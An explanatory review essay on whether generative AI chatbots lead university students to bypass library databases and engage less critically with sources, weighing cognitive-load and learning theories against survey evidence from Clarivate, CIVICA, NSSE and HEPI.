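# Generative AI, critical thinking and students' use of library resources

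## What the claim is and the terms it uses

Generative AI is software that produces text or other content in response to a request. The best-known examples, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are chatbots, which people use through conversation. University students now use chatbots for coursework they used to do with library resources, meaning the books, journals, databases, guides and staff help that a university library provides. Many librarians and teachers claim that this change leads students to bypass library sources and to think less about what they read.

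### One essay, prepared in two ways

Suppose a second-year psychology student has to write 2,000 words on whether later school start times improve teenagers' grades. She opens the discovery service on the library's website, a single box that searches the library's collections together. Her first search, "school start time", brings up thousands of results, many about sleep in general. She notices that researchers say "academic achievement" where she would say "grades", so she adds that phrase to her search. She reads the titles, looks at a dozen abstracts, drops an opinion piece and a study of primary schools, and downloads five articles. Two of them disagree, so she reads their methods sections to find out why and explains the reason in a paragraph of her essay.

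With a chatbot, a student can paste in the essay question. Seconds later she has a page of prose with arguments on each side, perhaps with links, and she can then ask for an outline, a comparison of the main studies and a list of references. Arthur Weiss, in *AI Deep Research and Why the Old School Has Closed* (2026), sums up the older routine of online research as "Search, Click, Read, Extract, Report" and the newer one as "Prompt/Ask, Verify, Synthesize".

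| Step | Through a library database | What a chatbot can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing search terms | The student picks keywords and changes them when the results disappoint | It turns a plain question into searches, or answers without searching |
| Scanning results | She reads down a list of titles and abstracts | It selects the material, and she sees a few links at most |
| Judging sources | She asks who wrote each item and how good its evidence is | Its selection stands in for her judgement unless she opens the links |
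| Reading | She reads the articles, or parts of them | It supplies a summary |
| Comparing | She sets the findings side by side | It writes the comparison |
| Citing | She takes the details from the article in front of her | It produces a reference list, which she has to check |

A chatbot can take over part of each of the six steps. Weiss points out that the researcher is still responsible for framing the question and making sure the answer is accurate. However, nothing forces a student with a deadline to check the answer.

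A student can also hand over much less of the work to AI. Cranfield University Library's guide for students, *What impact will these tools have on library search skills?*, recommends asking AI for synonyms to use in a database search, or for a summary to help decide whether a document is worth reading in full. A student who follows that advice still uses the database. Much work probably falls in between. *Academic Search Literacy In The Age Of Generative Ai* (Cai and Yatcilla, 2026) describes researchers who move fluidly between Google Scholar, library databases and generative AI. Using the library doesn't guarantee that students read their sources either, since they can cite an article after reading only its abstract.

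Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for handing a mental task to an external aid. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) uses Risko and Gilbert's definition of offloading as physical action that changes a task so that it demands less of the mind. Counting on one's fingers and writing a note are both examples. Offloading lowers cognitive load, the demand that a task places on working memory, and *Consequences of cognitive offloading* describes how this frees mental resources that would otherwise go into holding information in mind. Applying the term to chatbots stretches it, because a student who has a chatbot compare two articles may never make the comparison herself, whereas a note stores something she has already thought.

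### What kind of AI tool

How much work a student hands over to a tool depends on the tool. Cranfield University Library explains that a database matches the user's keywords to existing documents. Generative AI produces new text, and generative AI tools differ in what they search before producing it.

Chatbots sometimes answer without drawing on any documents, using only patterns that their language model (the underlying software, which learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text) absorbed in training. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of one researcher's doctoral dissertation and getting three different titles, all wrong. Fabricated references, meaning citations to works that do not exist, have the same origin. A language model learns what recurs in its training text, such as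 the form of a citation, far more reliably than a detail that appears once, such as the title of an obscure article, so it can produce a correctly formatted reference whose details are guesses. Later training does not fully remove this tendency. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this is because most tests of these models give full credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

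A chatbot can also search the web before it answers. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches documents and then writes an answer based on them, usually with links. This takes a few seconds and gives the student sources to check. The text around the links can still be wrong because, as Cranfield University Library warns, part of an answer may come from a source and part from the model itself.

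Several companies offer a mode for bigger questions that they market as deep research. ChatGPT's version may run for 5 to 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Research with ChatGPT* (2026), while it plans a series of searches, evaluates what it finds, refines its queries and writes a long report with citations. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tried it in *"Deep Research" Literature tools* (2025) and got a report of just under 10,000 words. He found that it could reach open-access papers but could not read the full text of articles behind paywalls. William & Mary Libraries caution students that most deep research tools lack access to all of the literature in the library's subscription databases. That barrier may not last, as by mid-2026 Weiss was describing more autonomous "agentic" tools that can work in subscribed databases. Products such as Elicit and SciSpace already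 searched only scholarly indexes when Tay reviewed them.

An AI search assistant is a generative AI feature inside a library database or discovery service that finds sources and summarises them. *2026 Top Trends in Academic Libraries* (Boyd, Costello and colleagues, 2026) names Clarivate, Elsevier and EBSCO among the vendors that promote such features. One such feature, Primo Research Assistant, writes its overview from the abstracts of five sources, according to Flinders University Library's *Primo Research Assistant* page. A student who uses it is using a library resource and generative AI at the same time, so the contrast between "AI" and "the library" does not fit this case well. The student may also finish without opening a single article.

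Tay has a similar complaint about the label "AI-powered search", which covers everything from summaries of ordinary results to full synthesis across papers. In *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, he blames many unproductive arguments on people using the same words for different levels of the technology. For instance, the worry about invented references applies most to a chatbot that answers from its training, while the worry that students no longer read applies to all of these tools, including the one on the library's own website.

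### The librarians' worry and the three claims inside it

Jane Jiang, who directs the libraries of a college in New Jersey, writes in *From Stacks to Support Hubs* (2026) that students bypass vetted academic sources and prefer quick, simplified answers, "a 'fast-food' style of studying that undermines critical thinking". The Association of College and Research Libraries (ACRL), the main American body for university librarians, makes a milder claim in the September 2026 revision of its *Framework for Information Literacy for Higher Education* (2015). It asks learners to remember that turning to generative AI for answers early in a project "may reduce the learner's autonomy or erode critical thinking".

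Morrison-Williams and Anderson, who run a library network, use the term "cognitive dilution" in *Renewing the Culture of Critical Thinking* for a weakening of attention, literacy and independent thought. They attribute it not only to AI but also to social media and schooling lost in the pandemic. If they are right, a decline in students' reading since 2022 would not by itself show how much chatbots had contributed.

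Maxwell Gray, a digital scholarship librarian at Marquette University, shares much of this unease in *It's Not Easy Staying Human* (2026). But Gray also believes that "this new technology will afford new forms and modes of thinking", and expects AI to strengthen some ways of thinking and weaken others. Meakin's *Exploring the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Higher Education Students' Utilization* (2024) had earlier considered benefits and harms side by side in theory.

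These opinions are worth considering because they come from people who work with students every day. But they combine three claims that need different evidence: that students open fewer library sources, that they engage less with the material they use, and that they suffer a lasting loss of skill.

Usage counts can settle much of the claim that students open fewer sources. Libraries have COUNTER reports, which are standardised counts of how often their users search, view and open a publisher's content. A fall in articles opened per student would support the claim, particularly if the fall were steeper among heavy chatbot users than among similar students who rarely use chatbots. Steady counts would weigh against it, as would a decline that began years before ChatGPT. Enrolment changes and cancelled subscriptions also affect the counts. The counts may also miss zero-click use, in which someone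 uses a source through an AI summary without opening it.

Engagement is the attention and effort a student gives to finding, reading and using sources. Download counts are a poor measure of it, because the psychology student might download five articles and read none, or open only two and read both to the end. A researcher has to observe how long students read and whether they follow links to check statements, or test whether they can explain afterwards why two articles disagree. The claim gains support if students with a chatbot do less of this than comparable students without one, and loses support if they do as much or more, for example because they use the time saved on searching to read more closely.

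Loss of lasting skill is the most serious of the three charges and the hardest to establish, because it concerns what students can do later without the chatbot. The best evidence would come from comparing two similar groups with equal skill at the start, one that used AI for months and one that did not, on the same unaided task. A lower score for the AI group would support the claim, while equal scores would count against it if the study was large enough to detect a difference. A weak essay written with a chatbot is little evidence of lost skill, because the student may have been tired or rushed and might do much better another day.

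Losing a skill also differs from never acquiring it. A doctoral student who has searched databases for years can get out of practice. A first-year student who goes straight to a chatbot may never learn to search, and a study that measured only declines in scores would miss him because his scores had never risen.

### Critical thinking and the ways of measuring it

In this debate, critical thinking means judging claims by their evidence, comparing sources and reaching a reasoned conclusion. The fullest attempt at an agreed definition is Facione (1990), *Critical Thinking*, a report for a committee of the American Philosophical Association. Over several rounds of written argument, which Facione circulated anonymously, 46 experts agreed to define critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" and identified six core skills: interpretation, analysis, evaluation, inference, explanation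 and self-regulation. The student uses evaluation when she asks whether a study of one school can support a conclusion about a whole country. She uses self-regulation when she checks her own reasoning, for example by asking whether she favours late school starts because she hates mornings.

The panel thought that a good critical thinker needs skills and also certain dispositions, such as curiosity, fair-mindedness and persistence in looking for relevant information. Someone who has the skills but does not use them hardly qualifies as a good critical thinker. The Center for Assessment (2021) gives the example of a person who can judge whether information is true but does not do so. The distinction between having a skill and using it is important with chatbots because they make it easy to leave a skill unused.

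Information literacy, the ability to find, evaluate and use information responsibly, overlaps with critical thinking but covers more of the search process. A student may reason well about articles a lecturer gives her without knowing how to find more. ACRL defines information literacy as a set of abilities that includes finding information reflectively, understanding how people produce and value it, and using it to create new knowledge and take part ethically in communities of learning. Since the 2026 revision, ACRL has also listed effective prompting of AI systems among the practices of information-literate learners. On that view, a student who replaces some keyword searching with skilled prompting has not necessarily become less information literate.

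Researchers measure critical thinking in three main ways. In a skill test, students read short arguments or sets of data and decide, often by multiple choice, which conclusions follow. Scores are easy to compare because everyone answers the same questions, but the test measures only what students can do when told to think. One assessment specialist on Facione's panel also noted that standard pencil-and-paper tests have great difficulty measuring self-regulation.

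Scored writing is closer to coursework. Markers read an essay and rate qualities such as its use of evidence and its handling of objections. Subject knowledge also affects the mark because, as the panel agreed, applying these skills well in a particular field can require knowing that field. If the writer used a chatbot, the mark may reflect the chatbot's work as much as the writer's.

The cheapest method is the self-report scale, a questionnaire on which students rate how far they agree with statements such as "I check the evidence before I accept a claim". It can cover habits and attitudes that a test does not. But it records what students believe about themselves, and a student who reads carelessly may believe they read very carefully.

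The three methods can therefore produce different results for the same person. The psychology student might do well on a skill test, hand in a polished essay that a chatbot mostly wrote, and rate herself poorly because she knows she never read the articles. All three scores could be accurate. Similarly, a survey in which heavy AI users rate their own thinking lower would not contradict an experiment in which their test scores held steady.

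## Theoretical arguments for and against

### Meakin and the technology acceptance model

In a 2024 literature review, Lynsey Meakin, an education lecturer at the University of Derby, tried to work out from theory how generative AI would affect students' use of library resources. The review contains no original student data. She submitted it in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so much of it concerns what AI could do for students rather than how they had used it.

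Meakin starts from the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s to explain why people take up some computer systems and ignore others. The model gives most weight to perceived usefulness, the belief that a system would improve one's performance, and perceived ease of use, the belief that using it would be "free of effort". These beliefs shape a person's attitude to the system, the attitude shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to use. The beliefs need not be true to have this effect, so a student may adopt a chatbot because she wrongly thinks its summaries are accurate.

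Meakin considers the benefits and risks of AI in four areas. AI can help students find material by interpreting plain questions and ranking results by meaning rather than keyword, but students may rely on its recommendations without checking them. Personalisation could bring library services to students' attention, but it could also narrow the range of views they see (though Meakin found little evidence for such "filter bubbles" in earlier research on search engines and social media). AI can also speed up research by summarising articles and formatting citations, but the summaries may omit important details and students may lose interest in doing their own research. Finally, AI might help students spot bias in a source, or it might give them ready-made answers and leave them less practised at evaluating information.

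She concludes, optimistically, that students who recognise that AI is useful and easy to use "should readily adopt it and fully utilize library services".

The model supports the prediction about AI adoption, but not the one about library use. It predicts whether people will adopt a given technology, and chatbots and library databases are different technologies that can do some of the same jobs. If ease of use drives adoption, students who find a chatbot easier may well stop using the database. The model is therefore at least as consistent with the librarians' fear as with Meakin's hope.

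Meakin argues that AI can list relevant sources, which students can then fetch through their own university's library. This requires that the sources exist, that the library holds them, and that students want more than the AI's summary. Her argument is stronger for AI search assistants, which are themselves library services.

Some early evidence suggests that chatbots send people to library resources, but only in small numbers. Kim and Stanislaw (2026), in *Understanding Generative AI-mediated User Engagement with Academic Library Resources*, studied web traffic at Drexel University in Philadelphia from August 2023 to October 2025. Chatbots sent more people to the library's sites after ChatGPT began listing its sources in late 2024. But over the whole period, AI platforms brought only 2,997 of the 159,940 visitors to the repository of Drexel's own research, about 2%, and fewer than 100 people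 to the library's discovery service. More than half of the AI-referred visits to the repository went to theses and dissertations, which anyone can read for free, so many of these visitors may not have been Drexel students. Visits to the repository from ChatGPT lasted 22 seconds on average, compared with 72 seconds for visits from the discovery service.

Yamson, Asimah and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Dynamics*, extended the acceptance model to cover both technologies and surveyed 1,581 students at eight universities in Ghana. About 42% said that AI had reduced their use of traditional electronic resources, and 58% said it had not. That would mean a large minority had substituted AI for some of their use of these resources. However, the figures may be unreliable, because exactly 244 students chose one of the answers in each of five different questions, which is an unlikely coincidence.

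### The case for harm

In the acceptance model, freedom from effort is an attraction. The argument that AI harms learning starts from the same premise, that people prefer low effort. It adds that AI removes the effort of searching for sources and comparing them, and that this effort produces learning. It also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that students do not put the effort they save into something equally instructive.

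The idea that people prefer low effort is well supported. Lodge and Loble (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, a report on Australian schools, cite research showing that people generally find mental effort unpleasant. Learners weigh up, often without noticing, whether a task is worth doing in their heads. But this is only a tendency. Rogers (2025), in *Why it is Worth Making An Effort when Learning With GenAI*, describes an "effort paradox" in which people avoid effort and also value it. Lodge and Loble similarly distinguish students who want to finish a task from students who want to understand a concept, and the same student may have either goal at different times.

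Generative AI gives students more opportunity than before to avoid the effort of searching and comparing, though whether it removes that effort depends on the tool and the student. A search engine only retrieves information, whereas generative AI, as *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) points out, can also synthesise it. Students may also skip the checking. In EDUCAUSE Review's *The Paradox of AI Assistance* (2025), Kate Hurley, then a final-year student, describes a friend who asked ChatGPT for court cases to cite in a law review article. The friend's editor discovered that the cases did not exist.

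The claim that the lost effort would have produced learning is the hardest of the three to assess. Three bodies of theory are relevant to it.

**Cognitive load theory**, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, begins with the limits of working memory. According to Lodge and Loble, people can process perhaps four new elements at once. Learning consists of organising new information into schemas, structures of knowledge in long-term memory that a person can later use without overloading working memory. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the theory's three types of load:

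- Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material. For the student writing about school start times, it includes the several ways in which sleep, age and family income can affect grades.
- Extraneous load comes from how the material reaches her. A confusing database menu adds to it, as do hundreds of irrelevant results.
- Germane load is the work of building schemas, such as figuring out why two studies of later start times disagree.

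According to cognitive load theory, AI helps learning if it removes extraneous load and harms learning if it removes germane load. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) argues that AI may do both at once, because a simplified presentation gives learners no reason to stop and think.

It is hard to know in advance which type of load a chatbot will remove. Choosing search terms is extraneous if the student is supposed to learn about sleep, but central if she is supposed to learn how to do research. The load is easier to classify once the results are known. In an experiment by Stadler and colleagues, students who used a chatbot reported less load and reasoned less well than those who used a search engine. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) interprets this as a reduction in germane load, but if the students had reasoned better, the same reduction could have been called extraneous.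 Because the theory can explain either result, it needs an independent measure of each type of load to support either side.

Cognitive load theory is also changing. Lodge and Loble adopt a revision by Kalyuga and Plass (2025) that drops germane load as a separate type, treats schema-building as part of intrinsic load, and gives the learner's goals a central place. Ram Ramachandran raises a more basic doubt in the conference abstract *Beyond Extraneous Load*. The theory developed around teaching in which the learner did all the thinking, and Ramachandran questions how well it fits a tool that processes information alongside the learner.

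**Desirable difficulties**, a concept from the psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, are conditions that slow a learner down now but improve memory later. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025) gives as examples spacing out study sessions, mixing topics, recalling material from memory and waiting for feedback. Producing an answer also helps. Lodge and Loble describe a classroom study in which students who came up with a vocabulary word from a cue remembered it better than students who only reviewed it. By analogy, the psychology student should remember more if she tries to explain why her two studies disagree than if she reads a chatbot's explanation.

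In related studies, researchers give students a hard problem before teaching them the method. *The Effortless Trap* (Brcic and Frljic, 2026) puts the average benefit at 0.36 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about 64% of a comparison group, and at 0.58 where the teaching followed the design closely. Still, searching a database is quite different from working with vocabulary cues or set problems. Nobody chose the difficulties of a library website for their educational value, as a teacher can when setting a problem.

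**Self-regulated learning** means planning one's own study, monitoring it and changing course when needed. Searching for sources requires a lot of this, since a student has to notice, for example, that her results are mostly about primary schools, try different terms and decide when she has read enough. Lodge and Loble point out that self-regulation is tiring, so students are tempted to hand it over to a chatbot along with the task. A chatbot's fluent answer can also make them think they understand the subject, so they see no reason to read further. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) also warns that people who offload work may not notice what they lose by doing so.

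### Where the theories predict opposite results

The three theories disagree about some ordinary uses of a chatbot, though writers who warn about AI often cite them together as though they agreed.

If a chatbot reduces thousands of search results to a list of six relevant articles, cognitive load theory implies that this should usually help the student, because she can save her working memory for reading them. But sorting through the results might have been a desirable difficulty that taught her something about the field, such as which questions researchers argue about. Theories of self-regulated learning focus on what she does next. If she reads the six articles and looks for gaps, she has lost little, but if she assumes the list completes the search, she has stopped managing her search.

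The conflict is sharper when the chatbot writes the comparison for her. A standard finding of cognitive load research is that novices learn well from worked examples, which show a complete solution step by step. A good AI-written comparison of two studies could serve as one, but research on desirable difficulties predicts that she would learn more by attempting the comparison herself. Brcic and Frljic try to reconcile the two by having students make the first attempt alone, then use AI that gives hints and examples without doing the work, and finally take a test without help. This is a plausible lesson plan, but it depends on a teacher to enforce the sequence, and most students who write essays with a chatbot do so unsupervised.

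The theories also differ on who is most at risk. Cognitive load researchers have found an "expertise reversal effect", in which support that helps beginners becomes redundant or harmful for people who know more. On that basis, first-year students would benefit most from AI explanations. Lodge and Loble expect nearly the reverse when students use AI without guidance. They think students with a lot of knowledge and good study habits will use it to learn faster, while novices will let it do their thinking and fall further behind. Both could be right if beginners benefit from studying an explanation but are harmed by pasting it into an essay. The average effect of "using AI" would then be of little use to a teacher, because it would combine the two.

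### The case against

The oldest opposing argument is that handing over routine tasks frees attention for more important work. ASCD's *When Are AI Shortcuts Bad for Student Writing*, an article for teachers, acknowledges that this is a natural expectation: if AI gathers the information and presents it in digestible form, students should be able to concentrate on making sense of it. Lodge and Loble give the example of a history student who lets AI check her grammar so that she can think about evidence and structure.

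They also cite an experiment with 240 students by Hong and colleagues, in which one group learned to delegate brainstorming and grammar to AI and keep the analysis for themselves. That group's critical thinking improved more than that of the comparison groups. The result only partly supports the argument, because the teachers had told these students what to do with the attention they saved. Without that instruction, students may use it for something else, such as another assignment.

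AI may also remove obstacles unrelated to the skill a course is meant to teach. In *From Overload To Agency*, Ong and Kayas (2026) are studying when ChatGPT can help international postgraduates who are not native English speakers. Unfamiliar academic conventions and the specialised language of a discipline add to these students' extraneous load and lower their confidence. A student who reads English slowly could use plain summaries to decide which of twelve articles to read closely. Native speakers new to a field have a milder version of the same problem, and a chatbot can supply the search terms they lack. In both cases, AI could lead students to open more library sources, and more suitable ones.

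Earlier technologies, such as calculators and search engines, also took over mental work and worried teachers. Kelly and Burkell (2025), in *A new kind of cognitive tool*, cite a magazine survey from the mid-1970s in which 72% of respondents opposed giving calculators to seventh-graders, who are about 12 years old. Many feared that children would lose the ability to do arithmetic. Kelly and Burkell find little empirical evidence that this happened, and consider the exchange reasonable anyway because pupils gained time for harder problems. The web raised similar fears when students began citing websites alongside books and journals. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) describes the shift of effort to technology as neither new nor unique to AI.

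*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Benge and Scullin, who found that people who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, contrary to the popular idea of "digital dementia". But they studied ageing adults, so their finding is little help in predicting whether a 19-year-old will learn to compare sources. The link may also arise because people whose minds are already in decline give up their devices.

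The history of older tools is reassuring only to the extent that generative AI resembles them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives the main reason to expect a difference: earlier tools took over storage and calculation, whereas generative AI can take over composition itself. A calculator does a small part of a mathematics problem, and someone still has to set the problem up. Kelly and Burkell think satellite navigation is a closer parallel, because it does nearly the whole job. They cite a review which found that people who rely on it more tend to know their surroundings less well. The same review found that people with a poor sense of direction use it more, which explains part of the correlation. Studies that only correlate AI use with critical thinking likewise cannot establish which affects the other.

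### The reply about novices

Defenders of the harm argument can accept nearly all of this for people who already have the skill, but they reply that students are at university to acquire it. Kelly and Burkell note that children usually learn arithmetic before they are allowed a calculator, whereas a new driver who always follows the navigation system may never learn to find the way. A student who has never compared two studies unaided resembles that driver, and if she asks a chatbot to compare them, she cannot tell whether the comparison is good.

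Lodge and Loble strengthen this reply by arguing that thinking critically about a study requires knowing something about its subject and methods. The attention that AI frees is therefore of limited use to a student who does not yet have that knowledge. For example, a student with a whole evening to judge a chatbot's claim about sleep and grades may still fail to see that the study behind it had no control group. Lodge and Loble accept, however, that students need no expertise to realise they are stuck or to ask for help, and that some skills in analysing arguments carry over from one subject to another.

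The reply is convincing about comparing and judging sources, which are part of critical thinking, but it less clearly covers searching. Brcic and Frljic accept that students must struggle with the skill they are learning, yet they count "the looking-up, the formatting, the dead ends" as work that AI may clear away. Librarians who teach information literacy would object to the first item, because they consider looking things up a skill worth learning. Much of the disagreement depends on whether database searching is to research what long division is to algebra, a task students can delegate with little loss once they know roughly how it works. If choosing and revising search terms is how students learn how a field is organized, they lose more by delegating it than it seems.

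The number of hours a student spends with a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to the risk. *Profiling cognitive offloading in LLM-mediated synthesis writing* (2026) studied students who wrote a text from several sources. It found that both the amount and the kind of work they handed over were informative, and it recommends measuring the two together.

### What each side should expect to find

Both sides expect students to produce better work while using a chatbot, so marks for AI-assisted essays cannot show which side is right. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) compare such marks to the results of cramming, after which a student may do well in the morning and remember nothing a month later. They recommend testing students after a delay, and on new problems, to find out what they have learned. The two sides make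 different predictions about those tests and about several things that researchers can observe sooner.

| What researchers could measure | If the case for harm is right | If the case against is right |
|---|---|---|
| Library articles opened per student | They fall as students take up chatbots, and fall most among heavy users | They hold steady or rise, as students follow up AI suggestions and search with better terms |
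| What students do with the time they save | They finish sooner and read less | They read more closely or compare more sources |
| An unaided comparison of new sources, weeks later | Students who used AI do worse than similar students who did not | They do as well or better |
| Differences between students | Novices lose the most | Novices and second-language readers gain the most |

A further experiment could test whether students learn anything from searching for articles. One group would use AI to find articles and another would do its own searching, but both would read and compare the articles themselves. If searching is routine work, the AI group should write better comparisons and know as much about the field a month later as the other group. If searching is part of learning a field, the AI group should know less about it, even after reading every article on its list.

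## Surveys of where students look for information

Librarians, researchers and companies have surveyed students many times since 2024 to find out whether they bypass the library. In one survey, only 10% of students said they begin their research at the library. In another, students' average answer was that they use library collections for their assignments "often". These seemingly contradictory results can both be true because the two surveys asked different students different questions.

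### Where students start and what they use

The 10% comes from Clarivate's *Students don't want AI to think for them* (2026), which describes a survey of more than 500 undergraduate and graduate students worldwide. Of these, 31% start a project in a general AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 10% at the library's website or a database, and 9% in a dedicated AI research tool. The other half start somewhere else, probably in a search engine.

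Clarivate sells AI tools to libraries, including ProQuest Research Assistant, which has had more than 470,000 users according to the company's *Improving student engagement and research persistence with AI* (2026). Clarivate benefits if librarians believe that students have moved to AI and want a more trustworthy version of it, which is roughly the conclusion it draws from its survey. The figures could still be accurate, but they would be more convincing if someone with nothing to sell had asked the same question and got similar results.

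Sciences Po Library's *A unique barometer on the documentary practices of CIVICA students* describes a larger survey, which covered an alliance of ten European universities called CIVICA. The alliance's libraries ran it in November 2025 with the polling company IFOP. They invited 72,000 students to answer a chat-style questionnaire on their phones, and 2,294 (about 3%) did. Cécile Touitou of the Sciences Po library in Paris, who summarised the results, reports that 71% of respondents use the internet to find information, 61% use generative AI, 59% use their teachers' reading lists and 38% use library catalogues. She places libraries "far behind" Google and ChatGPT.

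These percentages add up to far more than 100 because students could name several sources. A student who asks ChatGPT about a topic and then looks up books in the catalogue is counted in both the 61% and the 38%. The figures show how many students use each source at all, not where they start or which sources they have stopped using. Touitou also calls the 61% "regular" use, which is a stronger claim than reported use.

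Students can also use a library's collection without going through its catalogue. A student who finds an article through Google Scholar and opens it with her university login is reading something the library pays for. In the same survey, 81% of students said they use their university library, but more of them value it as a quiet place to work (75%) than for its digital resources (48%) or for borrowing books (39%).

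The National Survey of Student Engagement (NSSE), which American colleges use to ask students about their studies, has a question that avoids this problem. In NSSE's *Experiences with Information Literacy Topical Module* (2025), students report how often in the current school year they completed an assignment using "a library's physical or digital collection", from 1 (never) to 4 (very often). The question lists databases such as JSTOR and EBSCO as examples, so students can count an article however they found it. In 2025–26, about 2,600 students at private baccalaureate colleges, which mainly teach undergraduates, averaged 3.05, slightly above "often", according to St. Olaf College's *Experiences with Information Literacy Frequencies & Means* (2026). Getting help from the library averaged 1.69, between "never" and "sometimes".

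Students at large public universities might give lower answers, and a student could truthfully answer "often" even if a chatbot had summarised every article for her. Still, the average makes it hard to believe that students in general have stopped using library material.

The most representative of the recent surveys is British. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, with answers weighted to match the national student population. It found that 94% of the students had used generative AI to help with assessed work, and 49% had used it to summarise an article. The survey's sponsor, Kortext, has an interest in the subject, as the questionnaire names it as an example of an AI tool for summarising textbooks.

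In a new question, Stephenson and Armstrong asked students to choose the option that best described how they typically work with generative AI. Of those students, 37% lean towards AI, 34% lean towards "traditional sources" and 29% use both equally. Only 8% mostly use AI and rarely use anything else. But Stephenson and Armstrong define traditional sources as everything that does not involve AI, including webpages and lecture notes, so a student who relies on Wikipedia and her lecturer's slides counts as leaning towards traditional sources even if she has never opened a library database.

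In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 71% of students also said they use AI at least weekly to "discover and understand traditional sources". Using AI to discover sources leads students to them, but using it to "understand" them may mean either getting help with a difficult passage or reading a summary instead. One student wrote that AI had made them less likely to do independent research, while another wrote, "It's helped me tremendously to get many sources to write essays about."

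The same student can count as evidence for either side in these surveys, depending on how the question is worded. For example, the psychology student might ask ChatGPT for an overview of school start times, search the library's discovery service for "academic achievement", a phrase from its answer, and read five articles.

| Survey | What students had to report | Where she would appear |
|---|---|---|
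| Clarivate | The place where they start a project | Among the 31% who start in a general AI assistant |
| CIVICA, as Touitou reports it | Every source they use | Among both the 61% who use AI and the 38% who use library catalogues |
| Stephenson and Armstrong | The balance between AI and everything else | Probably among the 29% who use both equally or the 21% who use both but favour traditional sources |
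| NSSE, as St. Olaf College reports it | How often they use a library's collection for assignments | At "often" or "very often", if she works this way regularly |

Surveys of students' AI use also date quickly, and neither of the two described here is a good guide to students in 2026. In spring 2024, *Survey on Undergraduate Student Use of Generative AI* collected 250 responses from undergraduates at Farmingdale State College in New York. Of these students, 26% had never used generative AI, and 30% of those who had used it had done so only for personal purposes. The article suggests that ChatGPT was most respondents' only source of information, but the questions it reports cover which AI tools students used and for what, not which other sources they consulted. *A Survey on Student Use of Generative AI Chatbots for Academic Research* (Deschenes and McMahon, 2024) found that nearly 65% of 360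 students at Harvard had used chatbots for academic work or planned to.

### Satisfaction and trust

Students who use AI for coursework may still prefer other sources. In *Measuring University Students’ Satisfaction with Traditional Search Engines and Generative AI Tools*, Lund, Warren and Teel (2026) surveyed 236 students at American universities in the second half of 2025. The students rated how often search engines and AI chatbots give satisfactory responses, on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always). Search engines averaged 3.12, a little above "often", and AI chatbots averaged 2.11, close to "sometimes".

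Each score combines five kinds of information: jobs, coursework, topics the students are studying, news and the weather. Few people need a chatbot to check the weather, so the gap might be smaller for coursework alone. The sample is also unusual, because Lund and colleagues recruited whoever was willing and easy to reach, and three-quarters of the respondents were graduate students, came from the natural and computing sciences, or both.

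Price (2026), in *New Journal Article*, reprints the abstract of a related article in the *Journal of Librarianship and Information Science*, which compares chatbots, search engines and library databases. Lund and Teel also co-wrote that article, and it too draws on 236 American students. The two papers almost certainly use the same survey, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The abstract describes search engines as still "dominant" and AI as both complementing and competing with search engines and university libraries.

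Students' trust in AI depends heavily on the task. In the CIVICA survey, 86% of students considered AI reliable for translation, 71% for summaries and 69% for understanding complex concepts. Only 38% considered it reliable for finding scientific articles and 32% for suggesting sources, the tasks that library databases do best. In a 2025 University of Michigan survey, 80.7% of respondents were concerned about the accuracy of AI tools in academic research (Karabakal, 2025, *AI Use and Expectations by Students and Faculty*).

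Students use AI for these tasks despite their low trust in it. Nearly half of Clarivate's respondents use it to find scholarly sources. About 60% say they fact-check what AI produces "most of the time" or "always". Checking that often would make this use less risky, but students may overstate how careful they are.

Students' high trust in summaries is relevant to the claim that they engage less with what they read. In the CIVICA survey, seven in ten master's students agreed that they mostly read summaries of books and articles rather than the whole text, compared with 45% of doctoral students. The statement did not mention AI, so it also covers students who read only the abstract, as students did long before ChatGPT. Chatbots make it easier to skip the full text, but most respondents also said that their workload and deadlines left too little time for in-depth reading.

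Touitou makes AI sound less useful to students than her figures suggest. She contrasts the 61% who use it with "only 35%" who consider it useful and relevant. But the 35% comes from a question about which resources students find *most* useful. Web resources came first with 56%, followed by books recommended by teachers with 36% and AI with 35%. Everything else was below 20%.

### Differences between groups of students

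A survey's overall result depends on which students answer it. In the CIVICA survey, 63% of master's students used AI to find information, but only 35% of doctoral students did. Doctoral students preferred academic search engines such as Google Scholar, which 76% of them used. They were also half as likely as bachelor's students to turn to AI when they had difficulty with their research (15% compared with 30%).

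Only about 90 of the CIVICA respondents (4%) were doctoral or postdoctoral. Even a random sample of that size could be off by 10 percentage points in either direction. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 28-point gap between doctoral and master's students, but students who answer a library survey may differ from those who ignore it. AI use differed even more by subject than by level of study, with 70% of economics students using it compared with 32% of history students.

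Doctoral students use AI less, perhaps because many learned to search databases before ChatGPT existed and because they need original studies rather than overviews. They may also notice more of its mistakes. Karabakal interviewed 11 students, lecturers and staff members at Michigan and found that they could judge AI's answers in fields they knew well but struggled in unfamiliar ones. If that is generally true, the students who use chatbots most are often the least able to check them, which is why novices are central to the case for harm.

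Lund and colleagues found a similar difference in satisfaction. When they held factors such as age and frequency of use constant, graduate students rated AI 0.53 points lower than undergraduates did on the scale from 0 to 4. International students rated it 0.82 points higher than domestic students did, the largest difference between any groups they compared.

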